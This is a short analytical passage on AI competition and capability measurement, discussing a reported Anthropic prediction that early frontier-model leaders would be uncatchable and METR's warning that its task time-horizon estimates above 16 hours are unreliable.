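In a pitch deck for investors, which Amadori and colleagues quote from a TechCrunch report, Anthropic predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up later. If true, this would be a reason to rank AI companies higher than Amodei does. Outsiders can test the prediction by tracking how long rivals take to match each leading model. A delay that grows as AI does more of the research would support it, and a delay that stays the same or shrinks would count against it.

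Measurements of what AI can do are also becoming harder to use. Amodei cites an estimate by METR, which tests AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5 could do about four hours of human work with 50% reliability. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The tests can therefore still distinguish weaker systems, but they give little guidance about how quickly the strongest ones are improving.
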